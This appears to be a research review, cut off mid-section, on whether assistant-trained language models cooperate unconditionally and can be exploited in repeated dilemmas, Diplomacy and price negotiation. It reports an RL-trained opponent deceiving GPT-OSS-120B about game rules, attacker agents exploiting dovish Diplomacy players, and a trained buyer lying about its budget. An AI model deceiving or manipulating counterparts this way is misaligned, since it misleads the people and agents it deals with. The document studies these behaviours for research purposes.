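# Does helpfulness training make language-model agents cooperate unconditionally and easy to exploit?

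## Repeated dilemmas, exploitability and how assistants are trained

A large language model is a program that has learned to continue text, and companies usually train it further to act as a helpful assistant. These assistants now also work as agents that negotiate, trade and share resources with other programs, whose owners may have different goals. Training for helpfulness may make the assistants too trusting, so that they keep cooperating with a partner who cheats.

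A ten-round game is enough to examine whether a helpful assistant stops cooperating once it has good evidence that its partner will keep defecting. The partner defects in every round. Both players choose at the same time, without talking, and then learn each other's choice. The assistant cannot know in round one what kind of partner it faces, but it has good evidence after three or four rounds.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play games of this length against one another and against three hand-written strategies: one that always defects, one that always cooperates, and one that defects in the first round and cooperates in every later round. The prompt labelled the two moves F and J to avoid hinting at which was cooperation and which was defection.

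### The prisoner's dilemma, once and many times

The game is the prisoner's dilemma. In each cell below, the first number goes to the player and the second to the partner.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defecting always earns more than cooperating. A defector earns 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Two players who both follow this reasoning earn 1 each, but they would have earned 3 each if both had cooperated.

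Repetition changes this, because a partner can respond to a defection in later rounds. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability p, which game theorists call the "shadow of the future", and that the partner cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. Cooperating throughout earns 3 per round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − p). Defecting from the start earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperating earns more whenever p is above one half. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) told their models that another round would follow with probability 99 per cent, well above that threshold.

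In theory, the argument for cooperating in repeated games fails when the number of rounds is fixed and known. In a ten-round game, both players defect in round ten because no round follows it. Then nothing they do in round nine can affect round ten, so they defect in round nine as well, and so on back to the start. The proof assumes that each player is certain the other is rational, and stays certain whatever happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, people behave much the same in long games of known length as in open-ended ones, except in the final few rounds. For a language model, this means that the wording of the prompt matters. A model that defects from the first move of an announced ten-round game may be reasoning backwards from the end, so its play there is poor evidence of how it would treat a partner in a game with no known end.

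### Standard strategies against a defector

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) lists eight strategies that together cover most of the human play in earlier experiments. Four are enough here: always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects, then defects for the rest of the game. Over ten rounds against a partner who always defects, the four strategies score as follows.

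| Player's strategy | Player's total | Defector's total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always-cooperate | 0 | 50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 14 |
| Grim trigger | 9 | 14 |
| Always-defect | 10 | 10 |

Against a partner who never cooperates, tit-for-tat loses the first round 0 to 5 and draws the other nine at 1 each. Grim trigger gets the same result, because the two strategies differ only when a partner cooperates again after defecting. Always-defect does best, scoring one point more than either.

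A tit-for-tat player gives up that point to find out who the partner is, which is a small loss. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each over ten rounds, while a defector who meets a tit-for-tat player earns 14. If the partner is either a defector or a tit-for-tat player, tit-for-tat is better than always defecting when the chance of meeting a tit-for-tat player is above 1 in 17.

### Cooperation after defection

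A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a probability describes its play better than a fixed rule does. Write q for the probability that the player cooperates in the round after its partner defected. Against a partner who always defects, every round but the first follows a defection. With probability q the player cooperates, and gets 0 while the defector gets 5. With probability 1 − q both defect and get 1. On average, then, the two earn per round:

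- player: q × 0 + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q
- defector: q × 5 + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 + 4q

If q is the probability that a player cooperates after its opponent defects, tit-for-tat has q = 0 and always-cooperate has q = 1. Over ten rounds against a constant defector, a player that opens by cooperating scores 9(1 − q) on average and the defector scores 14 + 36q. With q = 0.25, the player averages 6.75 and the defector 23.

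The value of q also determines whether a partner gains by cheating. If a player always returns cooperation and forgives a defection with probability q, a partner who cooperates steadily earns 3 points per round in a long game. Constant defection earns 1 + 4q, which is more than 3 only if q is above one half. A partner can also alternate, defecting while the player is cooperating, for 5 points, and then cooperating for one round to win the player back, which earns 3q on average. This strategy averages (5 + 3q)/2 per round, which is more than 3 if q is above one third.

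Some forgiveness below that limit is useful, because players make mistakes. When two tit-for-tat players each misfire now and then, one slip sets off a long chain of retaliation, and over a long game they average no more than two players choosing at random: 2.25 points per round at these payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a calculation by Molander (1985) of how generous a tit-for-tat player can afford to be. With T, R, P and S for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the answer is the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). The two terms come to one third and one half, so the limit is one third. (The encyclopedia's text gives 25 per cent for these payoffs, which does not match its own formula.)

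### What counts as naive

People attach the word "naive" to several habits whose costs differ a great deal.

Opening with cooperation is hardly a mistake, since against a defector it loses one point, and only in the first round. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised a computer tournament between programs submitted by game theorists. The eight programs that never defected first took the top eight places, and tit-for-tat won.

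An agent that forgives one defection loses one more point if its partner keeps defecting, but if the defection was a slip, forgiving it lets cooperation continue for the rest of the game.

Cooperating in a known last round gives up two points if the partner cooperates and one if the partner defects, and this loss can occur only once per game. The partner has no later round in which to reward cooperation, so a player that cares only about its own points should defect. A player that also gives some weight to the partner's points might reasonably cooperate.

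Unconditional cooperation has no such limit on losses. In every round against a defector, the player scores one point less than it would by defecting, and the defector scores four more. A partner who notices this has no reason to stop defecting, so the losses can continue for as long as the game lasts.

Forgiveness that never runs out complicates the picture a little. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built an agent that answers a defection by defecting for a stretch, just long enough for the partner to lose more than it gained, and then returns to cooperation. They concede in a footnote that in an endless game a stubborn defector will exploit this agent endlessly often, once after each stretch of punishment. The losses do add up. But the defector pays for each of its gains, and would do better to cooperate,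 which is not true of a defector facing an unconditional cooperator. (The footnote also suggests a remedy: punish more heavily each time.)

Whether a high q is a failure also depends on the goal the model was given. Fontana and colleagues instructed their models to get as many points as possible in the long run, so a high q is plainly a failure there. A model given no goal could keep cooperating because it treats the joint score as its task.

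### Two measures of exploitability

Exploitability is how much a partner can gain at a player's expense. The simpler way to measure it is to pair the player with a partner that always defects. Lerer and Peysakhovich define a "safety" score as the player's reward against a defector minus the reward another defector would have earned in the player's place. In the prisoner's dilemma, ignoring the opening round, this score is (1 − q) − 1 = −q per round, where q is the player's rate of cooperation after defection. Either number can therefore be calculated from the other.

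A fixed defector is easy to run, and researchers can compare the results across models. It is also the easiest cheat to recognise. Against a player with q = 0.4 who always returns cooperation, constant defection brings the partner 2.6 points per round. That is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so the player looks safe enough. But a partner who alternates between cooperating and defecting gets 3.1 points per round and leaves the player with 2.1.

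The more demanding measure is to freeze the player and train an opponent against it with reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they bring reward. The opponent's reward is its own score. The player is exploitable if the opponent finds a way to cheat, but if the opponent ends up cooperating, the player has made cooperation the best reply.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, against a much larger one, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, which was kept fixed and set to low reasoning effort. In their game, two players exchange a message and then each propose how to split some coins. A rock-paper-scissors hand decides who values the coins more. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to gain at the larger one's expense, sometimes by misstating which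 hand wins. A scripted defector in a game without messages could not have exposed that weakness. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a longer or better training run might still find a weakness.

High cooperation in self-play, where copies of one model play each other, doesn't show whether the model cooperates unconditionally or is easy to exploit. Two always-cooperate players produce ten rounds of mutual cooperation, and so do two tit-for-tat players. In both cases nobody defects, so the players never have to respond to a defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested agents in a game called Coins, in which two players collect coins on a small grid. Any coin earns its collector a point, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses two. Agents that had learned to maximise the joint score had the best self-play score, 68, and the worst safety score,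 −58. The agent that punishes defection and then returns to cooperation scored 63 in self-play and −16 for safety.

Low cooperation in self-play is no easier to interpret. Liu and colleagues point out that replacing one version of a model with another changes both the player and its partners, and with them the history of the game. A version might cooperate less because it is more selfish, or because it reacts more sharply to a few early defections by its copies. Liu and colleagues therefore added tests in which different versions respond to the same record of past rounds.

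### How a model becomes an assistant

The first stage of training produces a base model, which learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. This model has not yet been trained to please a user, and when given the record of a game, it continues the record the way similar texts do. Its training text probably includes a good deal about the prisoner's dilemma, so Piche and colleagues left the game's name out of their prompts and called the moves A and B.

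The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. This is the first stage that trains it to be helpful and harmless. The examples show an assistant following instructions and trying to be useful, and some show it declining a dangerous request.

Preference training then pushes the model towards answers that people, or a model standing in for them, rate higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons between answers, then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on pairs of better and worse answers. This stage rewards helpfulness and harmlessness most directly, since raters typically judge answers on those qualities. Most developers train for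 both at once, which makes it hard to tell which one changed the model's behaviour.

Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programs that must pass tests. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model produce several answers to one problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Nobody rates these answers for kindness or tact. Developers may mix this stage with preference training or run it afterwards, so the order is less settled than for the earlier stages.

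Assistant training usually doesn't include an opponent with its own interests. Piche and colleagues describe current agents as products of single-agent training, which treats everyone else as part of a fixed environment. A payoff-trained agent, by contrast, is rewarded for its own score in a game with another player.

Developers sometimes release a model at several stages of training, which lets researchers compare them. Liu and colleagues tested three versions of each of seven families of open-weight models: the base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning, and a later version. In self-play with a long visible history, both fine-tuned and later versions cooperated less on average than the base models. However, the training method behind the later version varied by family. It was DPO for OLMo-3-7B, RLHF for Nemotron-Cascade-8B, and reinforcement learning for DeepSeekMath-7B, a model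 specialised in mathematics. Even within one family, turning a base model into an assistant changes several things at once, including how well the model follows the rules in a prompt. To attribute a change in cooperation to helpfulness, researchers would need two models whose training differed only in whether it rewarded being helpful.

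## How language models play against a partner who always defects

Researchers began pairing language models with partners scripted to always defect in 2023. Most of the models they tested stopped cooperating, some after a single defection and others after five or ten rounds. The clearest exceptions are a Llama 2 model that resumed cooperating with such a partner halfway through a long game and a group of agents that kept trusting their attackers in a board game about war and diplomacy.

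### Tests from 2023 and 2024

GPT-4 was hard to exploit in the ten-round games that Akata and colleagues ran. When its partner defected in round one and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 never cooperated again. The result held when the researchers changed the order of the options, their labels and the units of the payoffs. They remarked that such selfish play doesn't fit well with the usual view of these models as benevolent assistants.

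GPT-4 knew the number of rounds, though, and in a game of known length constant defection is the equilibrium, as Akata and colleagues acknowledge. Its partner defected once and then always cooperated, so with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting earned 5 points in every later round. GPT-4's defection may have been a punishment for the partner's early defection or just a way to score points. Either way, it did not keep cooperating with a partner who had defected, and it resumed cooperating only when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

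Language models looked far less guarded in a more complex game. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) adapts the board game Diplomacy, in which seven powers hold "supply centres" on a map of Europe and move military units to capture more. In the adapted version, a player earns points each year equal to its supply centres minus its units, and the game ends after a fixed number of years, usually ten. A player therefore scores more by disarming, provided that its neighbours don't invade. Players also exchange private messages before they move.

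Disarming can be a reasonable strategy in Diplomacy. For a simplified map with six or more players, Mukobi and colleagues proved that everyone disarming in the first winter is an equilibrium in a game of any length except three years. The proof depends on the threat that if one player attacks, the others will seize its supply centres. An agent that disarms but never carries out this threat is equivalent to a player who always cooperates.

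The attacker in Mukobi and colleagues' experiment switched between cooperating and defecting instead of always defecting. It first played exactly like the GPT-4 agent. Once three years had passed, or the other players were down to ten units in total, it switched to a program that earlier researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to play ordinary Diplomacy. When it held more than ten supply centres, or two years remained, it went back to playing like GPT-4, disarmed and collected its points. They measured exploitability as the attacker's points minus the average points the same country earned when one model ran all seven countries peacefully.

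A single attacker could profit at the others' expense. Two attackers together conquered more of the map, but each gained less because they had to share it. Mukobi and colleagues read through the games and found that agents did not defend against obvious attacks or organise a joint defence, and kept disarming beside plainly aggressive neighbours. They describe the agents' outputs as "extremely dovish and credulous" because the agents still believed attackers had peaceful motives long after the fighting had started.

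Some of this is probably weak play rather than excessive trust, since a model that can't place a unit to block an invasion will lose supply centres however suspicious it is. But poor tactics don't explain why an agent would call an invader peaceful. Defection is easier to recognise and punish in a prisoner's dilemma, where the prompt reports every defection and the agent can retaliate with a single letter. In Diplomacy, the agent has to infer hostility from the movement of units, rearm and persuade others to help. Mukobi and colleagues also ran only one game for each set of attackers, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

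Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma, and repeated each game 100 times. The partner cooperated with a fixed probability, which they varied from 0 (always defecting) to 1. They also quizzed the models on the rules, past moves and running scores. Most accuracy scores fell between 80 and 100 per cent, so misunderstanding of the game is unlikely to explain the results.

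With the last ten rounds in the prompt, the three models responded to hostile partners as follows:

- Llama 2 cooperated in almost no rounds, as long as the partner cooperated in no more than 40 per cent of them.
- Llama 3 stayed below 30 per cent with every partner who ever defected, even those who nearly always cooperated.
- GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20 to 40 per cent of rounds with partners who cooperated less than half the time, and it took much longer than the others to settle on defection.

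Against a constant defector, these rates are close to q, the rate of cooperation after defection. Across GPT-3.5's range, the defector earns 1.8 to 2.6 points per round and GPT-3.5 earns 0.8 to 0.6. Of the three models, GPT-3.5 came closest to behaving naively, but it still defected in most rounds.

When the prompt contained the whole history of the game, Llama 2 settled on defection within the first five to ten rounds, then gradually returned to cooperating. After round 50 it cooperated fully with a partner who had never cooperated. Fontana and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 may prefer positive-sounding options and have a limited ability to use information in long prompts. Prompt length matters, since Llama 2 kept defecting to the end when it saw only ten rounds. But a preference for cooperation may still determine what the model does once it loses track of the game's history. The other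 two models played the same way regardless of how much history they saw.

A partner who defects occasionally could do better against these models than one who always defects. When the partner cooperated in more than about 60 per cent of rounds, the play of both Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 most closely matched the always-cooperate strategy. Against an unconditional cooperator, a partner who defects in 30 per cent of rounds earns an average of 3.6 points per round, while the cooperator earns 2.1. The two models sometimes defected, so the partner would have earned less against them, but still well above the 1 point per round that a constant defector could get from Llama 2.

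*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) widened the range of scripts by matching language models with 240 strategies that researchers have collected since Axelrod's tournament. Games either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round. The models usually settled into mutual cooperation with cooperative scripts and moved towards defection against scripts that defect often. On average, they also built up a lead in points during the games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can outscore its partner only by defecting more often, so models with a growing lead can't have been cooperating unconditionally.

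It is hard to conclude more than that from the study. Singh and colleagues do not name the models they tested, and they contradict themselves on whether the models adjust to a change in the partner's strategy faster or slower than people do. That comparison used ten human participants.

### Twenty-five models against scripted partners

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of these, which Affonso calls cooperation games, set a player's own payoff against the group's. Four of the ten are versions of the prisoner's dilemma with different rewards for defecting, and three are public goods games, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. The other three involve a shared resource, a shared restaurant bill and a bar that is worth visiting only when it isn't crowded.

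The prompts explained the rules in ordinary sentences, labelled the moves with neutral letters, listed all earlier rounds and stated how many rounds there would be, usually ten. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models played against 13 scripted strategies, including always-defect, always-cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and random play. Sixteen mostly cheaper models also played one another and themselves, with five trials of each pairing in each game. Nine frontier models, which cost 10 to 30 times as much per trial, played only the scripts, once per script in each game.

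Affonso measured how often each model cooperated after its partner cooperated (r) and after its partner defected (q). The table gives both rates for eight of the models. The other columns use the standard payoffs and leave out the opening round. A constant defector earns 1 + 4q per round, as before, and a partner who always cooperates earns 3r.

| Model | r (%) | q (%) | Model's points against a constant defector | Constant defector's points | Constant cooperator's points |
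| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 0.96 | 1.18 | 2.78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2 | 18.3 | 0.82 | 1.73 | 2.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 | 0.95 | 1.19 | 1.94 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7 | 22.8 | 0.77 | 1.91 | 1.52 |
| Ministral 14B | 48.3 | 24.1 | 0.76 | 1.96 | 1.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 | 0.78 | 1.89 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.06 |

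The points are illustrative, not measured, because Affonso's rates combine all ten cooperation games and all partners, and most of those games have different payoffs from the ones used here.

An unconditional cooperator would have both r and q near 100 per cent. None of the 25 models is close to that, since the highest q, Ministral 14B's, is 24.1 per cent. A constant defector would gain very little from Claude Opus 4.6, the most cooperative model overall. Over ten rounds, at its measured q, Opus would average 8.6 points to the defector's 15.6, while tit-for-tat would get 9 to the defector's 14.

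Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and likens them to grim trigger because they forgive even less often than Anthropic's models. But a low q doesn't show that they play like grim trigger, since tit-for-tat also has a q of zero. The two strategies differ only when a defector has gone back to cooperating, and r combines those rounds with rounds in which the partner never defected.

For some models, a partner earns more by always defecting than by always cooperating. This happens whenever 1 + 4q is greater than 3r, which is true of eight of the 25 models: the last four in the table, plus GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5.3, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The main reason is usually that these models don't return cooperation often enough, and rarely that they forgive too much. GPT-5.3 cooperates after only 1.8 per cent of defections, but it also returns cooperation only 34 per cent of the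 time, so a partner earns 1.07 points per round by defecting and 1.02 by cooperating. DeepSeek R1 is more forgiving, but if it always returned cooperation, a constant cooperator would still earn 3 points per round against a constant defector's 1.91.

A subtler weakness of GPT-4o Mini is that its partner earns more by alternating between cooperation and defection than by always doing either. Alternating earns the partner (1 + 4r + 3q)/2, or 2.12, compared with 2.02 for always cooperating and 1.73 for always defecting.

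Llama 3.3 70B is the oddest case because it cooperated more often after its partner defected (22.2 per cent) than after its partner cooperated (14.3 per cent). Affonso points out that any partner able to learn this would defect. Against Llama 3.3, a constant defector would earn more than four times as much as a constant cooperator. But Llama 3.3 defects in about four rounds out of five, so even the constant defector would earn much less than the 3 points per round that mutual cooperation would bring. Affonso can't tell whether the pattern comes from preference training. Pooling results across games may also contribute to it, because cooperating means something different in a prisoner's dilemma than in a game about a crowded bar.

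### How firm the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is

Opus 4.6 cooperated in 71.5 per cent of rounds, more than any other model in the sample but slightly less than a tit-for-tat player would have in its place, which suggests that it is not easy to exploit. It played 72 ten-round cooperation games and cooperated in the first round of every one. In the remaining 648 rounds, its partner had just cooperated 469 times and just defected 179 times. A tit-for-tat player responding to the same moves would have cooperated in the 72 first rounds and the 469 rounds that followed a partner's cooperation, or 541 of the 720 rounds (75 per cent).

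Affonso's example of the model's play gives a different impression. In a prompt whose history ends with two defections by the partner, Opus 4.6 chooses to cooperate because "mutual cooperation benefits us both in the long run". At a q of 4.5 per cent, the model would cooperate after about one in 22 defections, so this answer is possible but far from typical. Affonso presents the 71.5 per cent figure alongside the example, but that figure mostly reflects how often the model's partners cooperated.

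The 4.5 per cent figure comes from a small sample, about eight cooperative moves in 179 rounds. Treating those rounds as independent gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 9 per cent, but rounds from the same game share a history, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

Many of the 179 pooled defections came from scripts that also cooperate, such as the random player, and a model might respond differently to a partner who always defects. A ten-round game against a constant defector has nine rounds that follow a defection, so if Opus 4.6 played each of the four prisoner's dilemmas once against that script, those games supplied 36 of the 179 rounds. If all eight forgiving moves happened in those 36 rounds, q against a constant defector would be 22 per cent, similar to Llama 3.3's pooled rate. Even that would be too low for a partner to gain by defecting constantly or by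 alternating, given how reliably Opus 4.6 returns cooperation.

That worst case is unlikely. In Affonso's breakdown of the standard prisoner's dilemma by opponent, Anthropic's frontier models cooperated 100 per cent of the time with the script that always cooperates but far less with the one that always defects. In the pooled data, Opus 4.6's cooperation fell from 100 per cent in round one to 71 per cent in round two, so it was already responding to partners who had defected only once. The older Llama 2 took five to ten rounds to reach the same point.

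### The last round

Opus 4.6 does leave an opening at the end of the game. Every model knew that round ten was the last. Affonso reports these cooperation rates across all partners in the cooperation games:

| Model | Round 1 (%) | Round 9 (%) | Round 10 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
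| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 |

In the experiments Affonso cites, people who know how many rounds a prisoner's dilemma will last typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperates for nine rounds and always defects in the last. Affonso compares this with a 1982 model by the economist David Kreps and colleagues, in which a rational player builds a reputation for cooperating and takes advantage of it by defecting at the end.

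The 57 per cent for Opus 4.6 probably understates how often it cooperates in the last round with a partner who has cooperated, because by then many of the scripts have defected and it has stopped cooperating with them. It cooperated in every round with the script that always cooperates. Its overall cooperation rate barely changes between rounds nine and ten, as one would expect if it applies the same rule in every round, regardless of when the game ends.

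A partner who knew this could cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. If Opus 4.6 always returned cooperation, the partner would finish with 32 points instead of 30, and Opus 4.6 with 27 instead of 30. Defecting earlier would not help the partner. Defecting in both of the last two rounds earns about 5 + 1.2 = 6.2 points, because Opus 4.6 nearly always retaliates in round ten, while defecting only in round ten earns 3 + 5 = 8 over the same two rounds. The partner gains 2 points per game, whatever the game's length. But in a real series of dealings, the last one might be the largest, and the loss could then be serious.

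Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models may value cooperation for its own sake, since their reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in the final round. Affonso's data can't rule out that the models simply don't reason backward from the final round. Affonso also writes that only cooperation of this kind "is robust to endgame exploitation". That is true for the partner, who need not fear betrayal by the model, but not for the person who deployed the model, since the partner can defect in round ten while the model still cooperates.

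A game with only one round poses the same problem as a known last round. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six recent models four one-shot dilemmas: a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player does best by naming a slightly lower price than the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the other player gains 2. All six models defected throughout, regardless of their size or whether they reasoned before answering.

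The instructions may explain why those models defected while Opus 4.6 cooperated in its last rounds. Tewolde and colleagues gave their models selfish goals, and in most of their explanations the models gave their own payoff as at least part of the reason. Affonso used no system prompt (the standing instructions that normally come before a conversation) and did not test different goals at any significant scale, so Opus 4.6 may have been playing for the joint score.

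Tewolde and colleagues also had the six models play repeated games with no known end, and games in which players could sign contracts or let a mediator decide for them. Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation. Repetition also helped, but far less when the players kept changing. The models defected in a single round but cooperated when a mechanism made it worthwhile, so they were not unconditional cooperators, at least under those instructions.

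### Differences between developers and versions

Affonso's main finding is that overall cooperation ranges widely, from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's six models average 55 per cent, Google's six average 32 per cent and OpenAI's eight average 28 per cent. Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation does. The evidence is descriptive, because each developer has too few models for a formal test.

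The cooperation rates also depend on whom the models played. The frontier models played only scripts, many of which cooperate readily. The cheaper models also played one another, including several that almost never cooperate. The partners of Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's budget model, had cooperated in the previous round only half the time, against 72 per cent for Opus 4.6's partners. After the opening round, Haiku cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds and Opus 4.6 in 68 per cent. If Haiku kept its own r and q but had partners that cooperated as often as Opus 4.6's did, its rate would be about 51 per cent, so the difference in partners accounts for nearly half the gap between the two models.

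Cooperation fell across successive versions of OpenAI's "Mini" models, from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 in GPT-5 Mini, but rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3 per cent in version 2.0 to 28.5 in version 2.5 and 56.8 in version 3. Neither trend extends to every later or larger model. GPT-5.4 cooperates at a rate of 48.4 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 35.7, cooperates much less than Gemini 3 Pro, at 56.2. Replacing one version with the next could therefore make an agent treat its partners quite differently, and these shifts don't follow from gains in ability.

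Cooperation after defection fell from 18.3 to 5.6 to 2.8 per cent across the three OpenAI models. In Google's Flash line it rose from 6.1 to 11.1 per cent and then fell to 0.3, the lowest figure in the whole sample. The newest model in each line was the least forgiving, although one developer's models had become much less cooperative overall and the other's much more. The 25 models differ mainly in how readily they return cooperation (r), which ranges from 2 to 93 per cent, while cooperation after defection (q) never exceeds about 24 per cent.

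Models that write out their reasoning before answering do not always forgive less. Turning reasoning on lowered q from 5.1 to 3.7 per cent in Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 11.1 to 6.6 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Flash. But DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 has a q of 22.8 per cent, compared with 8.8 per cent for DeepSeek V3, which doesn't reason first.

Affonso attributes the differences between developers to how they train their models, and in particular to Anthropic's "constitutional" method, in which a written set of principles guides the training. But the study compares finished products, and Affonso concedes that such observational data can't identify the cause. The results do count against the simple claim that assistant training makes models exploitable, because companies market all of these models as assistants and none of them keeps cooperating with partners who defect.

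### Whether any model cooperates unconditionally

Unconditional cooperation means cooperating at about the same rate whatever the partner has just done. GPT-5 Nano's cooperation rate barely changes with its partner's last move (2.1 versus 1.0 per cent), but it almost always defects. Llama 3.3 70B also responds only weakly to its partner, and it cooperates in about a fifth of rounds. Every model in Affonso's sample that cooperates in more than half of its rounds does so conditionally. The most forgiving of these is GPT-4o Mini, which cooperates in 50.3 per cent of rounds but still defects after more than four in five of its partner's defections.

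Llama 2 is the only model in these prisoner's dilemma tests that settled into full cooperation with a constant defector, and it did so only when the prompt contained a long record of the game. The 2023 Diplomacy agents came closest to unconditional trust in practice, in a game where nobody labelled the attacks as defections. The newest models in Affonso's study are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers have since released newer ones, and cooperation has changed so much between versions that these three models' results are a poor guide to how their successors will play.

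## How language models respond to a manipulative negotiator

In a prisoner's dilemma without messages, a partner can profit at a player's expense only by defecting, and the player learns of each defection at the end of the round. A negotiator can also profit by misleading the other side. A seller whose cost is $20 can claim that it is $45, plead hardship or falsely call an offer final, and the buyer may never find out. None of these tactics looks like defection, so a model that retaliates promptly against a defector could still lose money.

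A buyer who believes the seller's $45 claim and agrees to pay $46 is credulous, because it acts on an unverified claim from someone with a reason to lie. GPT-OSS-120B seems to have made this mistake when a trained opponent misstated which hand wins. A buyer who doubts the claim but pays $46 anyway, because the seller sounds upset or won't lower the price, is making a concession.

Either failure could come from too much goodwill or too little bargaining skill. Comparing sellers helps separate these explanations. A buyer with too much goodwill should pay more to a seller who begs than to one who bargains normally, whereas an unskilled buyer should get a poor price from both.

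### Buying on a budget

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, had language models bargain with a language-model seller over products from a dataset of Amazon prices. The buyer has a private budget and the seller a private cost. They have six rounds, and the buyer goes first in each. Every turn contains hidden reasoning, a message and a formal move, such as proposing a price, accepting one or quitting. The buyer is told to aim for spending as little as possible, "not just reaching your budget", so a buyer that overpays is not following an instruction to be fair.

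If B is the buyer's budget, C the seller's cost and P the price they agree on, the buyer's reward is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

When the buyer's budget is higher than the seller's cost, the buyer's reward is the share of the gap that it keeps. It gets 1 for paying exactly the seller's cost, and 0 for paying its whole budget or ending without a deal. If it proposes more than its budget or breaks the required format, the negotiation ends and it gets −1, the lowest possible reward. When the seller's cost is higher than the buyer's budget, any sale also earns −1, so the buyer should quit.

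One test product is a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget is $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24, which leaves a gap of $32.76. Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, opened at $50. The seller called that too low and asked for $60. In its hidden reasoning, Qwen3-30B described $60 as "still within my budget ($56)". It then offered $56 and told the seller this was its maximum. The seller accepted, and the buyer's reward was 0.

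The seller hardly needed to manipulate the buyer. The buyer opened at $50, which limited its reward to (56 − 50)/32.76, or 0.18, before the seller had written anything. It then misjudged whether it could afford $60 and disclosed its budget. Goodwill might explain why a buyer wants to settle quickly, but not why it gets the arithmetic wrong.

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-30B with reinforcement learning on its own reward. As the buyer, the trained model offered $10 for the same cologne and said its budget was tight. The seller refused, but volunteered that it couldn't go below $30. The buyer offered $25, the seller asked for $35, and the buyer offered $30, saying "I can go no higher". The seller accepted. Both sides had lied about their limits, since the seller could have gone down to $23.24 and the buyer up to $56. The buyer's reward was 0.79, which is the $26 it saved relative to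 its limit divided by the $32.76 between the two limits.

Qwen3-30B averaged 0.013 before this training and 0.766 after it, across 128 test products and with a seller that had no special personality. The best model without this training, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, averaged 0.402. Before the training, Qwen3-30B offered more than its budget in about 10 per cent of negotiations, while GPT-5.4 never did.

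Liu and colleagues sometimes use "base model" to mean Qwen3-30B before they trained it, but Alibaba had already trained this version to follow instructions as an assistant. The study includes no model without assistant training, so it can't show whether that training made the buyer worse.

### Pleading, insults and refusal

In further tests, the seller had one of three personalities. The begging seller pleaded for a better deal at every turn, the insulting seller used threats and abuse, and the unyielding seller refused almost every offer. The table gives the average reward of three buyers.

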